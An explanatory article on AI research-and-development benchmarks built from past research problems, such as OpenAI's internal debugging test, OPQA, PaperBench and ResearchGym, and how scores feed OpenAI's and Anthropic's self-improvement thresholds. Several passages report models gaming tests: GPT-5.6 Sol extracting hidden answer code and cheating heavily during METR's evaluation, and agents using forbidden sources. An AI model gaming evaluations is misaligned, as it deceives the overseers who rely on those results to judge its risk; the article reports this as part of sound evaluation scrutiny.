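# Benchmarks of AI research and development ability built from past research problems, and what a small gain on them can show

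## What these benchmarks are and what they are used to decide

A benchmark of AI research and development (AI R&D) ability is a set of problems that tests how well an AI model can do the work of improving AI systems, from writing training code to choosing what to study. Many of the benchmarks that AI companies now rely on consist of historical research problems, which human researchers solved in their own work and somebody later turned into a test. The companies use the results to judge how close their models are to research automation, meaning AI systems that do AI R&D with little or no human help. Under the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, that judgement affects what protections a model needs.

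The following problem is invented but typical. A team is training a language model on several hundred GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in machine learning. Faulty hardware stops the run several times, and each time the job restarts from its last saved state. By the end of the week, the model's error on its training text is falling faster than it should, while its error on text held back for checking has stopped falling. The researchers suspect the learning rate (the size of the adjustment the model makes at each step), then a bad machine, then a batch of new data. Each possibility takes hours to rule out because testing it requires a new run. On the fourth day of the search, someone finds the cause, which takes two lines of code to fix. The program that feeds text to the model does not save its place, so every restart sent it back to the beginning, and the model was memorising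 text it had already seen.

To turn this into a test, a builder copies the code as it stood before the fix, adds the logs and measurements from the failing run, removes the messages in which the team discussed the cause, and asks the model why the error on held-back text stopped falling. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published with the model to report its safety tests, includes a similar benchmark called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The model gets the code and run records in an isolated computing environment and has to explain problems such as an unexpected drop in performance or a strange training metric. Every problem had delayed a major project by at least a day.

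### The parts of a test

Each item in the benchmark consists of a problem, its files and its answer. The model works on the item as an agent, in steps and with tools. For example, it might open a log file, read it, write and run a short script to plot two curves against each other, and then choose the next file to open. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is the software that carries out its commands, returns the results, keeps a record of the work so far and stops the run when the time or budget runs out.

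One run of a model on one item is an attempt. A model's output is partly random, so two attempts at the same item can go differently. One may find the faulty data program in ten minutes, while another may use its whole budget investigating the learning rate. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the graders judge successful. A model that finds the cause in three attempts out of four has a pass rate of 75% on that item. The usual headline score is the average pass rate over all items. System cards often use the label "pass@1" for the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

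A score therefore measures a model and its harness together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different surrounding software might bring out abilities that the tests missed.

Some items ask the agent to improve a baseline, meaning working code or a model, rather than find a hidden cause. The score depends on how much the agent improves it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the baseline is a training script for a small language model, and the agent must make the training reach a fixed quality sooner on one GPU. When people have already solved the problem, their solution can serve as the reference solution, which graders compare with the agent's attempt. For the invented bug above, the reference solution is the explanation the team reached on the fourth day.

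### What AI research consists of

Debugging is one stage of a research project. A project starts when someone chooses a question, such as whether a model learns better from text sorted from easy to hard. Researchers then design an experiment, deciding which models to train, how large to make them, what to hold constant, and what result would count against the idea. Next they write the code and run the experiment, which takes considerable work on a large cluster. They debug whenever the results look wrong. Finally, they interpret the results, asking whether the gap between two curves is real, whether it would persist at a larger scale, and what to try next. In practice the stages overlap, and much of a researcher's skill lies in moving between them, for instance in suspecting that a disappointing result is due to a bug.

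Benchmarks cover these stages unevenly. Coding and debugging are easy to test, because a program either passes its checks or fails them, and the cause of a past bug is already known. Choosing a research question is harder to test, because it may take years to show whether a question was worth asking, and teams seldom record the ones they turned down. The self-improvement tests in the GPT-6 Astra card cover debugging, faster low-level code, more efficient training of small models and entries to data-science contests, but none requires the model to come up with a research question. The closest are a handful of auditing tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour that OpenAI's researchers came across in their own experiments, with no hint of what to look for.

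OpenAI emphasizes debugging for two reasons. Bugs waste computing time and delay tests of hypotheses, so a model that found them quickly could greatly speed up research. Many debugging tasks also require searching through a lot of information without building anything new, so OpenAI expects them to be "an early bellwether" of research ability. If debugging ability does develop early, though, a high score on debugging is weak evidence about the abilities that develop later.

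### Why builders use solved problems

Solved research problems are easier to grade than open ones, though open ones would resemble the real work more closely. If a model failed on an open problem, nobody could tell whether the problem had a solution, and if it proposed an explanation, checking it might take as long as the research. With a solved problem, the builders already have the answer and know roughly how long people needed to find it, so they can express a model's success in terms of human labour. The bugs in OpenAI's main debugging test took experienced researchers hours to days, although OpenAI describes its figures for individual bugs as very rough estimates. Solved problems also come from real work rather than being designed as fair puzzles, so they can keep the misleading clues and half-relevant files that the researchers had to sort through.

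Using past problems has drawbacks. Problems that are hard, well documented and definitely solved are scarce, so the benchmarks are small. OpenAI-Proof Q&A has 20 items and the debugging test has 41, so a single bug can move the debugging score by more than two percentage points. Models may also have seen the answers in training, since their training data can include fixes from code repositories and published papers. Finally, the problems that hold up next year's research may differ in kind from last year's.

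### What the scores help decide

Developers run these tests before releasing a model, largely because they worry that if AI systems did most AI research, new capabilities might arrive faster than people could test and control them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas it tracks for risks of severe harm, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. For each area, the policy sets two capability thresholds at which OpenAI must add further safeguards.

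For self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold when it is capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough to meet the Critical threshold. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and sustains that pace for several months.

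At High, OpenAI must have security controls that meet a standard set out in the policy, while at Critical it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI presents High as the earlier milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. This wording dates from April 2025 and may change. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

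Neither threshold is a benchmark score, so OpenAI sets what it calls an indicative threshold, a score on the debugging test below which a result counts as evidence that the model falls short of High. A model that cannot find bugs that experienced researchers found is hardly a highly performant research engineer, and OpenAI used its test results this way to rule out High for GPT-5.5. A high score would be weaker evidence that a model reaches High, because the threshold concerns the effect on a whole research staff and the test covers 41 bugs. OpenAI blurs this difference somewhat in the GPT-5.5 card by restating High as equivalence to "a performant mid-career research engineer". That is easier to test for, but a model with one engineer's skills does not necessarily have the same effect as giving every researcher an assistant.

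OpenAI also makes the judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, its leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from 2026, objects that this amounts to self-certification, because outside bodies had tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities but not self-improvement. The objection still applies to the later GPT-6 Astra card, whose self-improvement chapter contains only OpenAI's own tests. The question of what would make a research agent "superhuman" is also raised in the post, since models already outdo people at some narrow tasks. The framework has no criterion for this.

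Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, words its threshold differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, calls it "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power, with energy, robotics and weapons among the examples. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research itself. It will consider the threshold met under either of two conditions:

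- **Substitution.** Its models could take over all the work of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a comparable cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** AI progress speeds up dramatically, and automated AI research is a likely part of the explanation.

The acceleration condition is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that still greater acceleration looks likely if the trend continues.

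Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9 times (3 × 3). A year at the doubled rate would then multiply effective scale by roughly 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input to research doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

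For models past this threshold, Anthropic's plans include ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development work, systematic checks of how its models behave, and public risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

Tests built from past problems are relevant to whether a model could stand in for a research engineer, and so to OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's substitution condition. They cannot measure how fast whole generations of models improve, which OpenAI's lagging indicator and Anthropic's acceleration condition depend on. In September 2026 OpenAI used such tests to help place GPT-6 Astra below High. In November Anthropic used its rate of progress and the models it expected to build to determine that it had met its own threshold,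 as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Days earlier the independent evaluator METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

### From public contests to internal suites

The first tests of this kind were public and fairly modest. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University released MLAgentBench, about a dozen machine-learning tasks such as raising the accuracy of an image classifier. OpenAI followed in 2024 with MLE-bench, made from past contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset, and in 2025 with PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce published papers. Solutions to public problems are often public too, and contests differ from a laboratory's daily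 work. By April 2026 three of the four self-improvement tests in the GPT-5.5 card came from OpenAI's own records: changes to its internal code, bugs in its experiments and delays to its projects. By September OpenAI had dropped two of those three. It dropped the test of code changes because it was nearing saturation, the point at which scores are too close to the top to separate models. It dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the test built from project delays, after a review showed that some of the problems had no solution under test conditions. OpenAI kept the debugging test and a revised version of MLE-bench, in which contests from 2025 and 2026 replaced those that were no longer useful for separating models.

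## Tests made from a laboratory's own past research problems

OpenAI built two of its tests from problems that came up in its own research. It has since dropped one, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), and kept the other, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. Turning a real incident into a test item takes more than copying the files, and knowing where the process can go wrong makes it easier to understand OPQA's trouble with unsolvable problems.

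### Making an item

OpenAI describes each step of a simpler test, OpenAI PRs, in which a model has to reproduce code changes that the company's employees once made. For each task, OpenAI takes a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), restores the code to its state before the change, and gives the model a description of what the change should do. OpenAI then runs hidden tests on the model's modified code, and the attempt succeeds only if all of them pass. People write both the descriptions and the tests.

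An item that asks for a diagnosis follows the same steps, but each one is harder. One example is the invented bug from earlier, in which the program that feeds text to a model lost its place at every restart.

The builder needs an incident whose cause the team established. Teams often get a run working again by reverting to last week's code, without learning which of that week's changes caused the problem, and this leaves the builder with no answer to grade against. In the invented case, the symptom disappeared after the team changed two lines, so the cause is fairly certain.

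Next the builder restores the last version of the code before the fix and collects the logs, measurements and settings that existed then. Research code depends on other code, stored datasets and sometimes particular hardware, all of which keep changing. A program that ran on several hundred GPUs in March may not start on a single machine in June. The builder therefore has to decide whether the agent can run experiments or only read files. An agent that can only read files cannot use the method researchers rely on most, which is to change one thing and run the job again.

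After a builder removes the fix, the answer may survive in the code's version history, in a check added later to stop the bug coming back, or in the name of the next run (a name like "resume-fix-2" gives most of it away). Agents do find such clues. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model in one case extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer (quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *GPT-5.6*). But a builder can also remove too much. If a teammate had written the explanation in the restart log, deleting the log would hide the answer but also destroy the only evidence connecting the repeated text to the restarts.

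A hidden test can check a code change but not an explanation, so the builder also has to write a grading criterion that states what a correct explanation contains. A strict criterion for the invented bug would require the agent to name the text-feeding program and explain that it does not save its position. A loose criterion would also accept an answer that fails the strict one, such as "check what happens to the order of the data after a restart", which would have saved the team most of its four days.

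Last, somebody has to check that an agent could find the cause from what it receives. The best check is to give the same files and tools to a capable engineer who had nothing to do with the incident. The original team's success does not show that this is possible, because the team could also ask the colleague who wrote the data program, look at a dashboard that nobody archived, or start a trial run on a hundred GPUs. The test's builder is a poor judge too, because someone who already knows the answer tends not to notice that a clue is missing.

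### The rise and retirement of OPQA

Each of OPQA's 20 problems delayed a major project and took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, hence the name "OpenAI-Proof". Some influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. Together they caused at least 20 days of delay, so a model that did well on them would have been very useful to OpenAI.

The model had to explain each problem from the code and the run records, but did not have to repair anything. OpenAI reported the result as pass@1. In its description of the test, OpenAI does not say who or what judged the explanations, or how complete they had to be.

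Scores were low from the start. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported that the model's "thinking" version scored highest, at 2%. OpenAI said only that GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialised for programming, performed on par with the previous Codex model. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI gave three scores, the highest of which was 5.8%, by the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

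| Model | OPQA score | Where OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 2% | GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On par with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (number only in a chart) | GPT-5.2-Codex card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | GPT-5.5 card |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% (number only in a chart) | GPT-5.5 card |

One attempt at each of 20 problems can only give a multiple of 5%, so these figures must come from several attempts per problem or from partial credit. Six attempts per problem would fit, since 7 successes out of 120 is 5.8% and 2 out of 120 is 1.7%. The gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 is 4.1 percentage points, less than the 5 points that one problem is worth. The table therefore gives no good reason to think that GPT-5.5 was worse at this kind of work, and it shows no sign of progress since GPT-5.

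Such a flat line had at least three possible explanations. The problems might have been beyond any model of the time, the grading might have been too strict, or the items might have been faulty. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group in June 2026, it confirmed that some items were faulty. It wrote that, on review, OPQA "contained some problems that were not solvable under test conditions", which made the overall results harder to interpret. It did not say how many problems were faulty or why a model could not solve them.

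The number of unsolvable problems greatly affects what a score means. If 8 of the 20 problems were unsolvable, a perfect model would score 60%. A model that explained 3 of the 12 solvable problems would score 15%, although its pass rate on those 12 would be 25%. The pass rate on the solvable problems equals the reported score divided by the share of problems that are solvable. For GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 5.8%, this gives a very wide range of possible pass rates, depending on that share.

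| Unsolvable problems (hypothetical) | Highest possible score | Pass rate on solvable problems if the score is 5.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 100% | 6% |
| 5 of 20 | 75% | 8% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 12% |
| 15 of 20 | 25% | 23% |
| 18 of 20 | 10% | 58% |

The last row is the extreme case. A score of 5.8% is slightly more than one problem alone could contribute, so at least two problems must have been solvable if the graders accepted only correct explanations. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row is closest to the truth. The phrase "some problems" suggests one of the upper rows, but that is a guess from the wording.

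Faulty items of this kind only lower scores, so they make a model look less capable than it is, which is the wrong direction for a safety test to err. OpenAI cited OPQA as one of four tests when it ruled out High capability for GPT-5.2-Codex. The other three also informed that judgement, so the fault probably did not change the outcome. But a low OPQA score was weaker evidence than it seemed, and OpenAI kept using the test this way for most of a year.

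### The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation

The GPT-5.5 card already included the debugging test alongside OPQA. The test has 41 bugs and six auditing tasks. In the auditing tasks, the model looks for misbehaviour or faulty training environments that OpenAI's researchers had already found.

GPT-5.5 had the highest score in its own card, a median of 50.5%, which OpenAI did not consider a significant improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI did not say what the median was taken over, but repeated runs of the whole test seem most likely. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for the next generation, gives scores for three models, in descending order of size: Sol, Terra and Luna. It also lists GPT-5.5 at 50% rather than 50.5%, which could be due to rounding or a new run. In September OpenAI reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra.

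| Model | Debugging score | Equivalent out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.8% | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.3% | 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.05% | 32.0 |

OpenAI's headline score probably covers 41 tasks, with the six auditing tasks either among them or scored separately. The phrase "also includes" suggests that the six are extra, which would make 47 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 47 gives GPT-6 Astra's score or GPT-5.6 Sol's. As the right-hand column shows, those scores are exactly 32 and 28 out of 41. The other three scores don't match a whole number of bugs, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit in at least some cases.

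GPT-5.6 Sol solved the equivalent of seven or eight more bugs than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra added another four. OpenAI calls both steps meaningful improvements. How likely chance is to produce gains of this size depends on the error bars, which are discussed later. In the cards for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the models "still solve only a subset of difficult debugging tasks", although the share they solved had grown from about two-thirds to more than three-quarters.

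In the same card, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on a set of 41 past OpenAI bugs and 1.7% on OPQA, another set of the company's past bugs. Part of the gap must be due to OPQA's unsolvable problems. Part is probably real difficulty, since OPQA included only problems that had occupied a team for more than a day, whereas some of the 41 bugs took one researcher a few hours. Grading may account for some of the rest. To see how performance changed with task length, OpenAI sorted the 41 bugs by very rough estimates of how long each would have taken a researcher. It counted an attempt as successful if it gave "any assistance that would unblock the user", including a partial explanation, which is close to the loose criterion for the invented bug. OpenAI describes this criterion only for this analysis, so the 50.5% may have been graded differently. Even with the lenient criterion, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on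 bugs estimated to take longer, which fits the idea that OPQA's problems were harder.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra's 78.05% below its indicative threshold for High, so a model would have to explain the equivalent of more than 32 of the 41 bugs to reach it. Unsolvable items could also put a high threshold out of reach. If 5 of the bugs had no solution under test conditions, no model could score above about 88%, so none could reach a threshold of 90%. OpenAI's account of the debugging test does not mention a solvability review like the one that ended OPQA. The test's high scores show that most of its items are sound, since a model can hardly explain a bug correctly without enough evidence. They don't show whether the nine or so that GPT-6 Astra missed are sound, and a model would have to solve some of those to reach the threshold.

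Two months later, OpenAI gave a High rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, and kept the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that tier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating alone does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the debugging threshold, because High is not a benchmark score. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has separate sections for the evaluations used to assess High and for "additional informational assessments", a distinction OpenAI had not made in the self-improvement chapter for GPT-6 Astra.

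### What private items gain and lose

The main argument for building tests from internal incidents is realism, since real problems keep the clutter that invented ones tend to lack. OpenAI noticed this in its own cybersecurity tests, where the simulated computer networks had fewer of the "details and distractors" that networks collect in real use, which made the best line of attack easier to find. Using bugs from its own code also suits OpenAI's purposes, because its policy is concerned with whether a model could speed up its own researchers.

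Private items are also less likely to leak. In the Latent Space episode *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* (February 2026), Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI explained that the company had stopped using this well-known public test of coding ability because, they argued, it had become saturated and highly contaminated. GPT-6 Astra later showed signs of contamination on ExploitBench, a public test in which models write attacks based on known software flaws. It scored 100%, which OpenAI thinks may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different historical flaw and used that instead.

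Keeping items private only partly protects them from ending up in training data. OpenAI's training data includes information that its "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That data may not include the 41 bugs, but keeping them out depends on OpenAI's own filtering, and outsiders cannot search the data for them as they could search the web for a public item.

Outsiders also cannot check a private test for mistakes the way they can check a public one. When OpenAI ran SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark for finding flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers, it found that the grading program could not reliably trace a crash to the right source files. OpenAI built a better grader and told the benchmark's maintainer. No outside user could have done the same for OPQA. OpenAI reported OPQA scores from August 2025 to April 2026 under practically the same description, and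 the fault became public only when OpenAI reviewed its own test and chose to disclose what it found.

This dependence extends to outside evaluators of OpenAI's models. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI". METR's conclusion may well be right, but its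 reliance on OpenAI's scores makes it a less independent check than it appears.

Results on private tests are also hard to compare between companies. In the GPT-5.6 launch announcement, OpenAI lists Anthropic's and Google's models next to its own in the tables for coding and computer use, but the self-improvement table has only OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz complains that both OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, which leaves readers unsure whether a given score is good. He would like the companies to test each other's models and thinks the necessary data security is manageable. For the debugging test, OpenAI would have to either give a competitor its research code or run the competitor's model inside its own systems, and neither company is likely to find that easy.

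Smaller disclosures would be much easier for OpenAI to make. It could let an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement read a sample of the 41 bugs and check that each has a solution. For OPQA, it would only need to publish how many of the 20 problems were unsolvable and what each model scored on the rest. Those figures would show which row of the hypothetical table matches the actual results, without revealing any code.

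## Tests made from published papers and past competitions

Anyone can read a published paper or look up an old competition, whereas only people at OpenAI can examine its 41 bugs. A paper also gives a test builder more choices than a bug, which has only one cause to find. The builder can provide or withhold the paper's question, method, experiments and results.

### Three things to ask of one paper

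TIMING, a 2025 paper by Jang, Kim and Yang, proposes a method for estimating how much each reading in a time series, such as a patient's hourly hospital readings, contributed to a model's prediction. A benchmark builder could use this paper to test reproduction, improvement or discovery.

To test reproduction, the builder gives the agent a paper without its code. The agent has to write the code, run the experiments and arrive at the reported numbers. This takes a great deal of programming and debugging, as well as close reading, because papers leave out many settings. The paper supplies the question, the idea and the design of the experiments. The agent also knows that the method works, which makes failures much easier to diagnose. If its first run fails, it can usually assume that the code is at fault, while a researcher testing a new idea has to consider that the idea itself may be wrong.

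To test whether an agent can improve on a published result, the benchmark's builder gives it the paper, the working code and the reported score, and asks for a better score. The agent has to understand unfamiliar code, work out what limits the score, and compare variants fairly. It may not need an original idea, since training for longer or choosing a better learning rate may be enough. But nobody knows in advance whether a better score is possible.

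To test discovery, the builder deletes the authors' method from the code, leaves the older methods they compared it with, and asks for a method as good as the missing one. The agent now has to come up with the idea as well as implement and test it. It still gets the question, the data and the measure of success, and it can guess that a method better than the older ones exists, since the paper would not have been published without one.

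None of the three requires an agent to choose a question worth studying or to decide how to measure success.

### Reproducing a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 20 papers presented at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It can browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or at anyone else's replication. The team found that agents had used a forbidden source in 10 of 646 runs, and scored those runs zero.

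The agent must submit its code with a script that runs all the experiments. The testers run the script on a clean machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. A language model then grades the outcome against a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The root requirement is that the code reproduce the paper's main contributions. The branches divide this into smaller requirements, down to ones an expert could check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these smallest requirements in total. Some concern whether the code implements a step correctly, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Reproduction means matching the paper's results, so the requirements about code and execution are there to give partial credit.

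An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. The authors' involvement is probably PaperBench's greatest strength, because they know which details matter to the result. Counting branches, the rubrics range from 94 entries for a paper on generative models to 2,551 for one on neural networks that solve physics equations. The 8,316 parts are weaker evidence than 8,316 separate problems would be, because an agent that misunderstands a method can fail hundreds of them at once.

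In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 13.2%. Most of the models often stopped early, either because they treated the task as finished or because they met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a harness that kept agents working until time ran out and prompted them to work piece by piece. With this harness, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the software that ran them. The agents' final scripts ran for an average of only five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, which suggests that they left out most of the computationally heavy experiments.

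For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had a machine-learning PhD or were studying for one, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model led early on because it wrote a lot of code in the first hour, but then it barely improved, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours of work. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because it uses the best of three human attempts and the participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

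Later scores are scarce. LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, a public leaderboard, lists only one model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 63.5%. It does not show whether Kimi took the full test or PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which the judge reads the code without anyone running it. The difference matters because o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test with the same harness. Kimi's score could mean that models have passed the human result of 41.4%, or only that they now write code the judge rates higher than o1's.

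OpenAI no longer seems to rely on PaperBench. It used a ten-paper subset to assess GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025, but by September 2026 PaperBench was missing from its list of self-improvement tests for GPT-6 Astra. Cost may have played a part, since a 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 per paper, plus $66 for grading. Outside researchers still use PaperBench. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) included it in experiments with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models. Those scores are not comparable with scores from the original judge, because the study used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. When Starace and colleagues compared the two judges, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human graders much less often.

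### Competing with past contestants

On Kaggle, a competition's organiser publishes a dataset, withholds the answers for part of it, and ranks contestants by how well they predict those answers. The final ranking is a ready-made record of what people could do. For *MLE-bench* (2024), OpenAI picked 75 competitions from more than 5,600, looking for clear instructions and skills still relevant to machine learning, and avoiding datasets that were popular outside Kaggle.

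According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), an agent receives the competition's instructions, the data and a local server for checking its entry. It must then prepare the data, choose and train a model, and produce a valid file of predictions. The easiest problems would take a person less than two hours and the hardest more than ten. The agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its entry meets Kaggle's standard for human contestants.

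In a competition, the agent has to find its own solution, but it rarely needs to discover a new method. It can do well by cleaning the data carefully, picking a suitable known model and tuning it. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as engineering rather than science, because it improves the result on one fixed problem, whereas a scientific advance should hold up beyond the setting that produced it.

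Models have become much better at this kind of engineering. In October 2024 the best combination of model and harness, o1-preview with AIDE, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By February 2026 the best score was 64%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents.

OpenAI has since rebuilt the test as MLE-Bench Revised, which has 72 problems. It kept the original competitions that gave the most information about models' abilities and replaced those that were saturated or "low-signal" with newer ones. OpenAI does not define "low-signal", but the term presumably means that a better model does not reliably get a better score, for instance because the result depends heavily on luck. The system card does not list the removed tasks or give their number, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the set, even though its competitions are public.

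OpenAI gives two examples of problems in the revised test, both from biology. One is the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, in which contestants predict how cells respond to changes in their genes. The other is a 2026 challenge from OpenADMET, a project on predicting how potential drugs behave in the body. If these are typical, a high score is evidence of skill in applied machine learning generally, but only indirect evidence of an ability to improve AI systems.

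An agent taking the revised test can submit up to three entries to a leaderboard and see its test score each time, so it can adjust its approach much as a Kaggle contestant would. Instead of awarding medals, OpenAI then gives each solution a percentile rank among strong solutions that it generated beforehand. The new scores therefore cannot be compared with the earlier ones, which rose from 17% to 64%, or used to compare the model directly with human contestants. OpenAI considers the revised test closer to saturation than the original but more informative.

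### Finding a method that the builders withheld

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds a discovery test from TIMING and four other papers. The team started with 1,387 papers that major conferences singled out in 2025. They used automatic filters to find 90 that had public code and data and needed only modest computing power, then chose the five by hand. Most of the five cover several datasets or settings, so the test has 39 sub-tasks.

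For the TIMING task, the builders kept the data, the scoring program and the code for older explanation methods, but removed all code for the method that Jang, Kim and Yang had proposed. They also wrote a short description of the goal, including a table of results with a blank row for the agent's own method. To check the setup, they put the missing method back and confirmed that it came close to its published scores. They also checked the files for leftover hints. During the test, agents could search the web only for material from before October 2024, and the builders blocked 160 addresses connected with the five papers.

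The main score on this task is based on how much the model's prediction changes when the readings that a method ranks as important are replaced. A large change means the method picked readings that mattered. The replacement is an average value in one version of the score and zero in the other. An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts.

| | Score with average values | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|
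| Agent, mean of three attempts | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| Agent, best attempt | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Best older method (baseline) | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Withheld method | 0.463 | 0.602 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues count the agent's best attempt as better than the human method, TIMING, because they average its results on two versions of the score. On the first version, which uses average values, the attempt reached 127% of TIMING's score and beat the baseline by 31%. On the second, which uses zeros, it reached 87% of TIMING's score and fell 8% below the baseline. These results average out to 107% of TIMING's score and the 11.5% improvement over the baseline that they report. Someone who needed a method that did well on both versions would still have reason to choose TIMING.

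The agent did, however, find a method of its own. It measured how far the predicted class was ahead of the alternatives, averaged the explanation over slightly noisy copies of the data, and smoothed the result over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this as a new method that complements the withheld one. They attribute the success to a good first idea and unusually disciplined work, since the agent recorded its results and made changes deliberately. The other two attempts went badly, averaging about 0.2 on the first version of the score.

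Across all five tasks, this was the only one of 15 runs that beat the baseline, and the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Some of the other results look better than they are. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best run reached 94% of the human method's score, but the older methods it was given at the start already reached about 99%, so the agent had made things worse. When the baseline is this close to the human method, a high percentage of the human score is weak evidence that the agent discovered anything.

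The team gave the agent a short description of the withheld method to test whether agents lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. No run with this hint beat the baseline. On a task about training robots and game-playing systems with generated experience, the agent understood the hint and planned a suitable generator, but the generator never produced any data, and the final score was less than 2% of the human method's. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held the agent back more than a lack of ideas did, but their results are a little more mixed. On a task about splitting scientific text into units for a language model, the run with a hint reached 83% of the human score, compared with 49% for the best run without one, so the idea apparently helped there.

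These results describe agents from 2025, and newer ones may do far better. On one test of scientific work in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. A failure by GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence about what a model released a year later can do.

### Improving on published work

In two benchmarks from 2026, the agent receives the existing solution and has to improve on it. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney's *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) counts any improvement on the published score as a success. Lyu and colleagues, who built MLS-Bench, try to count only improvements that come from a better method.

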